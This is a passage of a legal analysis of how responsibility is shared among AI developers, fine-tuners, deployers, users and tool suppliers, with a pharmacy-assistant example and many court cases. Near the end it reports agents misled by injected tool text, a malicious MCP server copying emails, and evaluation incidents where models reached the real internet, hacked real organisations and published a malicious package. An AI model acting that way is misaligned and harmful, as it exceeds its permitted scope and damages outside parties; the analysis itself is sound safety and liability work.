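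A can also release the model in stages. It might give twenty firms access for three months, watch for unexpected uses, and only then publish the parameters. A would know its partners and see their results during the trial, so several conditions of the reliance test could hold again. If one of the firms made pharmacy software, A might learn about missing strengths before a child was harmed. But this protection ends once the parameters are published, and A would learn little from selected firms about what criminals will try.

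### The open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from preparing the two sets of documents that Article 53 requires, one for the authorities and one for firms like B. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

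The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Training A's model took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fourteenth of that threshold, so A could probably use the exemption.

The exemption is justified by the transparency that publication provides, but that transparency is only partial. B can examine all 8 billion parameters and still not learn what A found in its tests. The exemption removes A's duty to describe the model's limits even though B has no contract under which to ask about them. A narrower exemption that still required developers to publish the serious faults they know about would be a very small burden on them.

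B gets no such relief, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems also cover open-source systems. They would apply to B even if it gave the assistant away.

The second exemption, in the new Product Liability Directive, covers free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If A is a group of volunteers, the family has no strict liability claim against it. But B has built A's model into a commercial product and, according to the directive's recitals, can be liable for defects in the free component as well as in its own work.

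If C is also liable, B and C share A's part of the loss. In the earlier example, A, B and C owed 10, 50 and 40 per cent of €300,000. Without A, B and C would split the loss 50 to 40, so B would owe about €167,000 and C about €133,000. A firm that saves money by using a free model should set some of it aside for insurance.

The outcome is less clear if A is a company that gives away its model to attract customers for its paid cloud service. Under the recitals, supply in exchange for money is commercial, and supply in exchange for personal data usually is too, but they do not settle this case. A court could reasonably call the release commercial, since A expects to earn from it. A could still argue that the defect arose only when B altered the model outside A's control, but the model already tended to guess before B altered it.

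The victim is worst off if B is also a volunteer and the parent downloads a free assistant at home. In that case, perhaps nobody is strictly liable, and the family would have to prove that somebody was negligent.

### The platform that hosts the model

Although a platform such as Hugging Face doesn't train the models it offers or decide what people do with them, it can remove a model from public view or put a warning on its page. This restores a little of the control that A gave up. Two Chinese courts have considered when such a platform must act, in a dispute over Ultraman, a Japanese science fiction hero.

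Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over a platform that let users train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image generator. One user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model and trained an add-on that let other users generate close copies of the character. The Chinese licensee sued the platform, which replied that it only provided a service and that its users had supplied the pictures.

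In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement. Hogan Lovells summarise the court's reasons. Ultraman is famous, so the infringement was easy to spot, and the platform had shown such images among its homepage recommendations. The add-on reproduced the character reliably, whereas ordinary image generation is hard to predict. The platform earned money from memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. It had announced that it would not review uploads, and it started blocking infringing material only after the lawsuit, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

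The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and add-ons and to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant asked for. It did not require the platform to delete everything its users had uploaded. The claimant appealed, but in December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and rejected a further claim of unfair competition.

A Shanghai court reached the opposite result in November 2025, in a case about Medusa, a character from an animated fantasy series. It ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan, according to Chinese press reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform owed nothing because it had set up a complaints procedure and put copyright rules in its user agreement, and nothing showed it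 was at fault.

The two results are compatible if a host's duty depends on what it could easily notice and what it did to promote the model. On that view, a host would rarely be liable for B's assistant, because nobody can see from a file that the assistant will double the dose of one syrup, whereas anybody can recognise Ultraman. This would change if the host recommended the assistant to pharmacies, or did nothing after a pharmacist reported the error. EU law similarly protects hosts that do not know about illegal content and remove it promptly once they do. These rules concern copyright and illegal content, however, and a court might expect more of a host where people's health is at stake.

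### Whose act is the misuse?

The hardest cases involve someone who alters a model to do harm. One view is that only that person is responsible for the harm. English and Scottish law often treats deliberate wrongdoing by a stranger this way. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire.

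Supporters of open release add that it makes other people more careful, or at least enables them to be. Outsiders can examine an open model in ways they cannot examine a closed one. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. In July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, dozens of companies signed a letter, organised by Nvidia, saying that open systems help "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Few developers would publish their models if they were held responsible for everything strangers did with them.

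The law also supports the opposing view, that a developer must allow for alterations it can foresee. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left two horses unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone at them, they bolted, and a policeman was hurt while stopping them. The Court of Appeal held the driver's employer liable because the driver should have guarded against exactly this sort of mischief. A developer that knows how often people remove safeguards resembles the driver more than the cinema's owner. The developer has also created the danger by a positive act, which it cannot undo.

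In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety testing before release for all models, open and closed. Masnick (2026) replied on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic has released no open-weight models and competes with companies that have, while Nvidia sells the chips that run these models.

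Neither view works for every release. What matters is how bad the harm could be and how much the release adds to the risk. The two multiply. If a disaster would cost £10 billion and similar models are already available, a release might raise its yearly probability by only one in a million, an expected loss of

£10 billion × 1/1,000,000 = £10,000 a year.

If the model is the first that could help cause the disaster, and it raises the probability by one in a thousand, the expected loss is £10 million a year. The first developer might justify its release by the model's benefits, but the second would need far stronger reasons.

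Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing models. If every new release is only 2 per cent more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say it has added little, even though capability doubles after 35 releases. They therefore advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

Delaying the open release of a leading model can also matter, even if others would release a similar one anyway, because it could give software companies time to fix the flaws that such a model can find. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, the delay might last about that long.

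| | Similar open models exist | The release adds a new ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary harm, such as a wrong dose | Publish known faults and leave tests for each use to the firms that adapt the model | Also test the model after typical fine-tuning and release it in stages |
| Severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon | Test the worst case and consider the total risk | Keep the parameters private unless worst-case tests show that the danger is small |

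A's model belongs in the top left cell. Many other models can answer questions about medicines, and B was responsible for testing this one for use in pharmacies. But A failed to disclose on the model card that the model tends to guess, which would have taken only one sentence.

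## Deployers and users: who must check the output

Regardless of how a model reaches the market, a deployer puts it in front of people and a user acts on its answers. In the pharmacy example, the deployer is the chain, C, and the user is D, the pharmacist or parent. C may trust the supplier's model or rely on D to notice mistakes, while D may simply trust the assistant.

### What usage policies hand to the deployer

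A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that restricts what customers may do with a model. The large developers use these policies to make customers check risky output, but their requirements differ. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review a product's advice to consumers in listed fields, such as healthcare, law and insurance, before it goes out. The customer must also disclose the use of AI. Google's 2025 terms for developers building on its Gemini models ruled out clinical practice and medical advice altogether.

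Under terms like Anthropic's, C could use the assistant at its counters, where a pharmacist reads each answer first, but not in an app that tells a parent the dose directly. Google's terms would have ruled out both. OpenAI's wording is open to dispute, because C might claim that a pharmacist who once approved the assistant's instructions was "appropriately involved".

A developer that requires professional review evidently doesn't consider unreviewed answers safe. C therefore has a concrete reason for doubt and could hardly argue later that it trusted the model to get doses right by itself. But these policies don't specify what the reviewer should look for. A pharmacist who knew that the assistant answers without asking for the strength would check the strength every time, while one who had only heard that answers need "review" might just check that the dose looked sensible.

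The policy gives A limited protection. A's contract is with B, so the condition applies to C only if B passes it on. If A's own servers showed dosing answers going straight to customers' phones at midnight, A would also struggle to claim that it relied on professional review.

### The app and the developer interface

Deployers often try a developer's own chatbot before buying an assistant. That chatbot may behave differently from the product they end up with, as a dispute over voting questions in autumn 2026 illustrates.

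Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven AI products before the American midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and the firm Dewey Digital collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races, using questions from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

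Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which companies build the model into their own products. The testers said they had found comparable results on the web version, as NPR reported in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Either way, a newspaper that builds a voter guide through the developer interface cannot rely on those safeguards. Some may be inactive there, which would leave the guide less protected than Anthropic's own site. If the testers are right, the safeguards make little difference even when they are active.

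Web search is one of the safeguards. In its 2026 account of its election safeguards, Anthropic says that in a test with over 600 prompts, two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms. These figures do not measure how often the models answered correctly. A company that uses the developer interface must turn on the search tool itself. A deployer unaware of this might see Claude look up a deadline in Anthropic's app and then launch a product that answers without searching.

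Deployers had fair notice that a company's chatbot and its developer version could have different safeguards. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that before the 2024 election, two companies gave the same explanation for bad answers in an earlier test. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta representative referred developers to a guide on responsible use but was not sure whether it covered elections.

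A deployer should not assume that the safeguards in a developer's own app come with the model. C needs to test the assistant through the connection it will use, with its own settings and instructions. It should also ask its supplier for a short list of the app's protections that connection lacks.

### Three rulings on users who could have checked

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", a word Google's search box had suggested. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that its AI writes from the search results. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices, such as luring people into subscriptions they did not know they were buying. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention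 the publisher.

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries went to court, and on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's content only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

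Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement is normally still liable for it, even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview likewise made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The same point weakens Google's argument when providers of most other AI assistants make it, since they also offer to save users the trouble of looking things up.

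The ruling is an interim injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault, so the court did not decide whether Google had been careless. The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. These publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. In June, Google was reportedly preparing to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

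Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view and expected users to understand AI overviews as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin case was about trade marks and unfair competition, where the issue was whether the overview was Google's own commercial communication.

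In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, Judge Tracie Cason in the US state of Georgia ruled for the company. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Cason dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice by OpenAI, the ABA Journal reported.

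According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia law requires, for defamation, a statement that readers could reasonably take as fact, and the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's claim that way. Riehl knew that chatbots invent things and had seen OpenAI's warnings. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, according to the ruling as quoted in a commentary from the think tank AEI.

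The user himself lost money in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rules. It also blamed the chatbot, in effect treating it as "a separate legal entity". The British Columbia tribunal that heard his small claim called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

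| | Munich | *Walters* | *Moffatt* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who was harmed | The publisher | The radio host | The user |
| Did the reader have reason to doubt the answer? | Usually not, in the court's view | Yes, and he did | No |
| Did the claim require fault? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who won | Mostly the publisher | OpenAI | The user |

Readers could have checked the answer in all three cases, so the possibility of checking cannot by itself explain the results. In *Walters*, the reader did check, and nobody else is known to have believed the claim. If ChatGPT had made the same claim to someone who had never seen a warning, the judge's first reason might no longer have applied, although Walters would still have had to prove carelessness. How each company presented the answer also mattered. OpenAI offered a general tool with repeated warnings, whereas Air Canada's chatbot answered questions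 about the airline's own fares on its own website.

The pharmacy chain C is in much the same position as Air Canada, because its app answers questions about medicines that C sells. But the parent at home has the bottle and can check its strength in seconds. A line under each dose telling the parent to compare the strength on the label would help C far more than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. The child can't check anything, though, and a warning to the parent does not automatically defeat the child's claim.

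Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that companies should be as liable for their AI as for human staff. Otherwise, they could escape liability by replacing staff with software. This argument is convincing for claims by customers and other outsiders, but it does not settle how C and its suppliers should share the loss. Schneier also estimates that if 10 per cent of Google's AI summaries are wrong, its 5 trillion searches a year produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many errors to leave for readers to find.

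### When the company says the user misused the product

In some cases, the company argues that the user should not have been using the product that way. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that misuse or unforeseeable use had caused his death at least in part. It cited its terms, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

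Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company's rule against a particular use tends to weaken this defence, because companies rarely forbid uses they have not foreseen. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages if the jury assigns part of the fault to the user.

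OpenAI's own precautions matter too, since a party that has not taken care itself cannot rely on others to do so. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The parents will presumably argue that OpenAI knew this and so had little reason to rely on a distressed teenager to follow its terms. OpenAI's response is only a pleading, so it does not show that a court would accept the defence.

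The misuse defence would do little to help C, because a parent who asks a pharmacy's app for a dose is using it as C intended.

### Two law firms and a brief nobody checked

Professional users have less excuse for not checking AI output. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the same client. A lawyer at Ellis George used Google's Gemini and two AI legal research tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to K&L Gates without saying that AI had produced it, and K&L Gates put the material into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

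Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle evidence disputes, could not find two of the cases and asked about them. K&L Gates removed them and filed a new version that still contained at least six AI-generated errors. Wilner wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him, or at least made him curious enough to look up the cases. He had come close to putting invented law into a court order. He struck out the briefs, denied the client the evidence it sought and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100, but did not punish the lawyers individually.

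Each firm could have assumed that the other had checked, but the reliance principle would protect neither. Lawyers who sign a brief in an American federal court certify that they have made reasonable inquiries, so K&L Gates could not leave the whole check to the other firm. Ellis George should not have passed on citations it had never looked up. As with the liver tests in the halothane case, both parties should have checked.

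K&L Gates has a partial excuse for the first brief because it did not know that AI was involved. Wilner called the undisclosed use of AI "flat-out wrong" because it exposed the other lawyers to a risk they could not see. The excuse ended when Wilner asked about two invented cases. These were a concrete sign of error, and the firm should then have checked the other 25 citations before filing again.

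### Do professionals notice wrong advice?

A lawyer can look up a case in about a minute, but a doctor often has no similar reference for checking an AI's suggestion. Several experiments have measured what happens when that suggestion is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked on six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The first group's suggestions were all correct, while the second group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since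 the second group's other three suggestions were correct, the loss on the faulty cases may have been about twice as large.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 American hospital clinicians. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0 per cent of the written cases correctly. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the researchers added images showing what the biased model had based its prediction on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The clinicians mostly failed to recognise the bias from the images.

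Experience helps people catch AI errors, but only to a degree. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The system gave the wrong category for 12 of the mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
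| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may reflect how difficult those images were. All three studies also took place away from real patients, whom doctors might examine more carefully. But the researchers made errors unusually common. Decades of research on vigilance suggest that people are worse at noticing rare errors, so a reliable system may get less scrutiny than the ones in these experiments. The same problem is likely to affect people who approve an agent's actions one at a time.

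A deployer can easily overestimate what a human check adds. Suppose C's assistant gets one dose in 200 wrong, and pharmacists who work out the dose for themselves would miss one error in 20. C might then expect a wrong dose to reach a patient in

1/200 × 1/20 = 1/4,000

of all cases. But if the pharmacists see the assistant's answer first and come to trust it, they might miss half of its errors. The rate is then

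1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400,

which is ten times higher. The first calculation treats the assistant and the pharmacist as independent, and the experiments give good reason to doubt that they are.

C can make the pharmacists' check more independent by having them enter their own dose before they see the assistant's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested measures of this kind with 199 people. The measures reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but participants liked them less. Airports project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. C could similarly show its pharmacists an occasional wrong dose, provided the software stopped it before it reached a customer. C would then at least know how many errors they miss.

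### Blame and the nearest human

It may seem unfair to blame professionals for errors they so often miss, and Madeleine Clare Elish makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Designers, managers and machines share control, but the person nearest to the accident is easiest to see and formally in charge.

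One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at a height where they had rarely done so. They handled it badly, and much of the public discussion was about their mistakes. Elish thinks people gave too little attention to how automation had left the pilots with a difficult task and little practice at it.

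In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, whereas prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

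By contrast, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver but ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

Two experiments have examined how ordinary Americans would judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 people to judge a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI advised an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of the doctor to a comparable degree.

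Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 per cent when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5 and 78.7 per cent. In the brain-bleed case, participants blamed the radiologist less when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

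These results only partly support Elish, because doctors who make the same mistake as the AI do not attract extra blame. They risk more blame when they disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. That gives them a reason to follow its advice even when they doubt it, which would make them less useful as a safeguard.

The main reply to Elish is that professionals are paid to verify. Patients trust a pharmacist because the pharmacist checks prescriptions, and lawyers charge clients for checking that their citations are real. The learned-intermediary rule also depends on such a check. If professionals could escape responsibility by blaming the AI, their clients would lose a protection they had before AI. This reply is convincing in *Lacey*, where the lawyers had the tools, the knowledge and a clear duty to look up the cases. It is less convincing when a professional sees only a score without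 reasons, or has only a few seconds to check each answer.

Employers strongly influence which of these situations their staff are in. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that a German business's duty to select, instruct and supervise its staff extends in principle to its technical devices, including AI. The business must also coordinate how staff and devices work together. The law expects only what is possible and reasonable, and Mayrhofer thinks courts should use research from other fields to decide what that is. For example, experiments on overreliance can show which precautions work.

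The pharmacist at C's counter should have noticed that the dose was in millilitres with no strength given, and would probably share the blame. But if C expected one pharmacist to approve 120 answers an hour, each answer would get 30 seconds, including the time to find the bottle and speak to the customer. C would then have created much of the risk, and shouldn't be able to blame only its employee.

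The parent at home has no professional training and may be looking after a feverish child at two in the morning, so C can't reasonably treat the parent as its main safeguard. C could instead have the app ask for the strength printed on the bottle and refuse to give a dose without it. The parent would then have to look at the label before getting an answer, whether or not they doubted what the assistant wrote.

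## Agents and tools: reliance in chains built while running

Until now, C's assistant has only written answers for somebody else to act on. If C also lets it reorder medicines, it becomes an agent, acting by itself and dealing with outside services. Some of these services may belong to companies that A, B and C have never heard of.

### How an agent works through a task

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model its standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools with a short description of each. The model can't reach the outside world directly, so it writes a request, for example to look up how many bottles of a syrup are left, and the program sends it to the tool. The program adds the text the tool returns to what the model has already read, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the model reports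 that the task is done. Some agents can also hand part of the work to other agents.

Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. C decides that its shelves should stay full, and the agent decides how to fill them. Reed and colleagues add that an agent built by another company may tolerate more or less risk than its user would, and that the user may find this hard to notice or correct.

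Developers used to write a separate connection for every pair of assistant and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets them write one connection for each assistant and one for each tool. Linking ten assistants to fifty tools therefore takes 60 connections instead of 500. The supplier of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that sends the agent a list of tools, with a description of each in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The model chooses a tool largely based on these descriptions. The server can also notify the agent during a session that the list has changed.

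### Partners that nobody selected

When buying B's assistant, C could ask about B's experience and negotiate a contract. But an agent may find a tool in a public directory and use it seconds later. Nobody has judged whether the supplier is competent, and the supplier has not agreed to do anything for C in particular. Two of the conditions for reliance, a qualified partner and a separate task, are therefore in doubt from the start.

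A tool can also change after C has approved it. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported on an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. After about fifteen harmless versions, its publisher released one that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Careful examination of an earlier version would have given a company good reason to trust that version, but no evidence about the next one.

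Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act rests on unstated assumptions about the product. The Act works best if a system has clear boundaries when it goes into service, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a recognisable role. An agent that picks its own tools fits none of these conditions well. For example, the Act's rule on written agreements with tool suppliers, which exempts free and open-source tools, is difficult to apply because a provider can hardly sign an agreement with a supplier that its agent has not yet found.

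Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles C's plan. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, setting prices and ordering stock. A later version, supervised by a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The results with Anthropic's staff were poor evidence of how the system would perform in a newsroom full of people trying to outwit it, and C should be careful about relying on a trial in one friendly shop.

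### The condition of the tools

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They combined automatic scanners with measures of how actively programmers maintained each project. By those measures the projects looked healthy, but the scanners still found many problems:

| Problem | Share of servers |
| --- | --- |
| A general security vulnerability | 7.2% |
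| Signs of "tool poisoning", where a tool's description could mislead the model | 5.5% |
| Known patterns of programming bugs | 14.4% |
| "Code smells", signs of poor design that make software harder to maintain | 66% |

Most of the servers had no detected vulnerability, but an agent may use several in one task. If it picked five at random, the chance that at least one had a general vulnerability would be

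1 − (1 − 0.072)⁵ ≈ 31%.

Real agents don't choose at random, and popular servers may be better or worse than average. Scanners also raise false alarms, and a flaw may not lead to an accident. Still, the study shows that active maintenance is a weak sign of safety, although it is one of the first things a busy buyer would look at.

Published safety information is scarce for finished agents as well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agent products. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these companies may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results, but C can't rely on results it hasn't seen, any more than B could rely on A's unpublished tests of incomplete questions.

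### Sixty bottles or sixty cases

Suppose C connects the assistant to two tools: a stock tool from company E, which reports what is on the shelves, and an ordering tool from wholesaler F. One of C's shops is 60 bottles short of the children's syrup, which costs £3 a bottle. E's tool counts in bottles, as shops do, and returns the number 60, which the agent enters in F's order form. F's tool counts in cases of 12, as wholesalers do, so it processes the order as 60 cases. The next morning, a lorry delivers 720 bottles, with an invoice for £2,160 instead of £180.

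Both tools worked as their makers intended, and each followed the conventions of its trade. Pharmacist D had also approved the order on a screen that read "Order 60 × children's fever syrup?"

| Party | What it knew | What would have prevented the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, base developer | Its model tends to proceed when a detail is missing | Training the model to ask which unit a number refers to |
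| B, which built the agent | Both tools would exchange numbers through the agent | A trial order through both tools |
| C, deployer | The shop normally orders five cases at a time | A limit on the price of any single order |
| E, stock tool | Its numbers mean bottles | Adding the word "bottles" to each result |
| F, ordering tool | Its numbers mean cases, and this order was twelve times the usual size | Asking for confirmation of unusual orders |
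| D, pharmacist | The shop needed 60 bottles | Checking the total price, if the screen had shown it |

This is a combined risk, so the parties should have compared plans. But E and F may not know about each other, and they could not reasonably ask every possible partner. A directory of 1,000 tools contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs that an agent might combine.

The duty to compare them should therefore fall mainly on whoever connects the tools. That is B if B sold the agent with both tools installed, or C if C added F's tool later. If the agent found F's tool by itself, the duty should fall on whoever let it choose freely, since a company should not be able to avoid a duty by leaving the choice to software. This extends the German cases a little, but it follows the same reasoning as the rule that a surgeon who coordinates an operation is responsible for how the specialties fit together.

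E and F still have a smaller duty to state their units where an agent will read them. This takes almost no effort, and a court might well call E careless for giving "60" without a unit now that E knows machines will act on it. E and F would probably owe less under American law, because a stock tool works without an ordering tool and so falls outside the duty to warn in *DeVries*.

The loss here is purely financial, so contracts would mostly decide who bears it. If the mismatch between the tools had been in strengths instead of quantities, the shop might have received the wrong medicine, and the same omissions would matter in a child's negligence claim.

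### Text that misleads the agent

Text that a tool returns can misdirect an agent, because the model reads information and instructions in the same form and may act on either.

The tool's supplier should keep misleading text out of its own descriptions and data, but if the tool fetches web pages, the supplier can't vouch for all of them. A can train the model to treat text in a tool's reply as information, not instructions, though A cannot promise that this will always work. B and C are better placed to limit the damage, because they decide what the agent may do after reading the text. If the assistant can read supplier websites but can't place an order above £500, a misleading website can cost C at most £500 per order.

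The problem is well known, so none of them can claim to be surprised by it. C should plan for a misled agent, as a careful driver plans for pedestrians who cross against the lights. Although C may rely on E to be honest about its own stock figures, it can't rely on the agent to recognise every dishonest sentence from other sources.

### The open connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests the model's hacking ability with exercises in which it must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The firm Irregular built some of these exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had reached the real internet during the exercises and broken into the systems of real organisations.

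Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

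Anthropic relied on Irregular to provide a sealed environment. It could have checked that the environment was sealed before each exercise, and it acknowledges that both companies could have examined the connections, network logs and model transcripts more carefully. This was a poor case for reliance anyway, because Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its public products. Omitting them makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but it left the environment as the only protection for outsiders, as Anthropic largely concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

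By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and in some the model wrote that its target was real. Anyone reading the transcripts of those runs at the time could have stopped the exercise. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and afterwards.

The fact that other leading developers used Irregular was no substitute for checking the firm. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the same fault affected tests of models from OpenAI and Meta. Each company might have been reassured that the others used Irregular, but they were all exposed to the same mistake.

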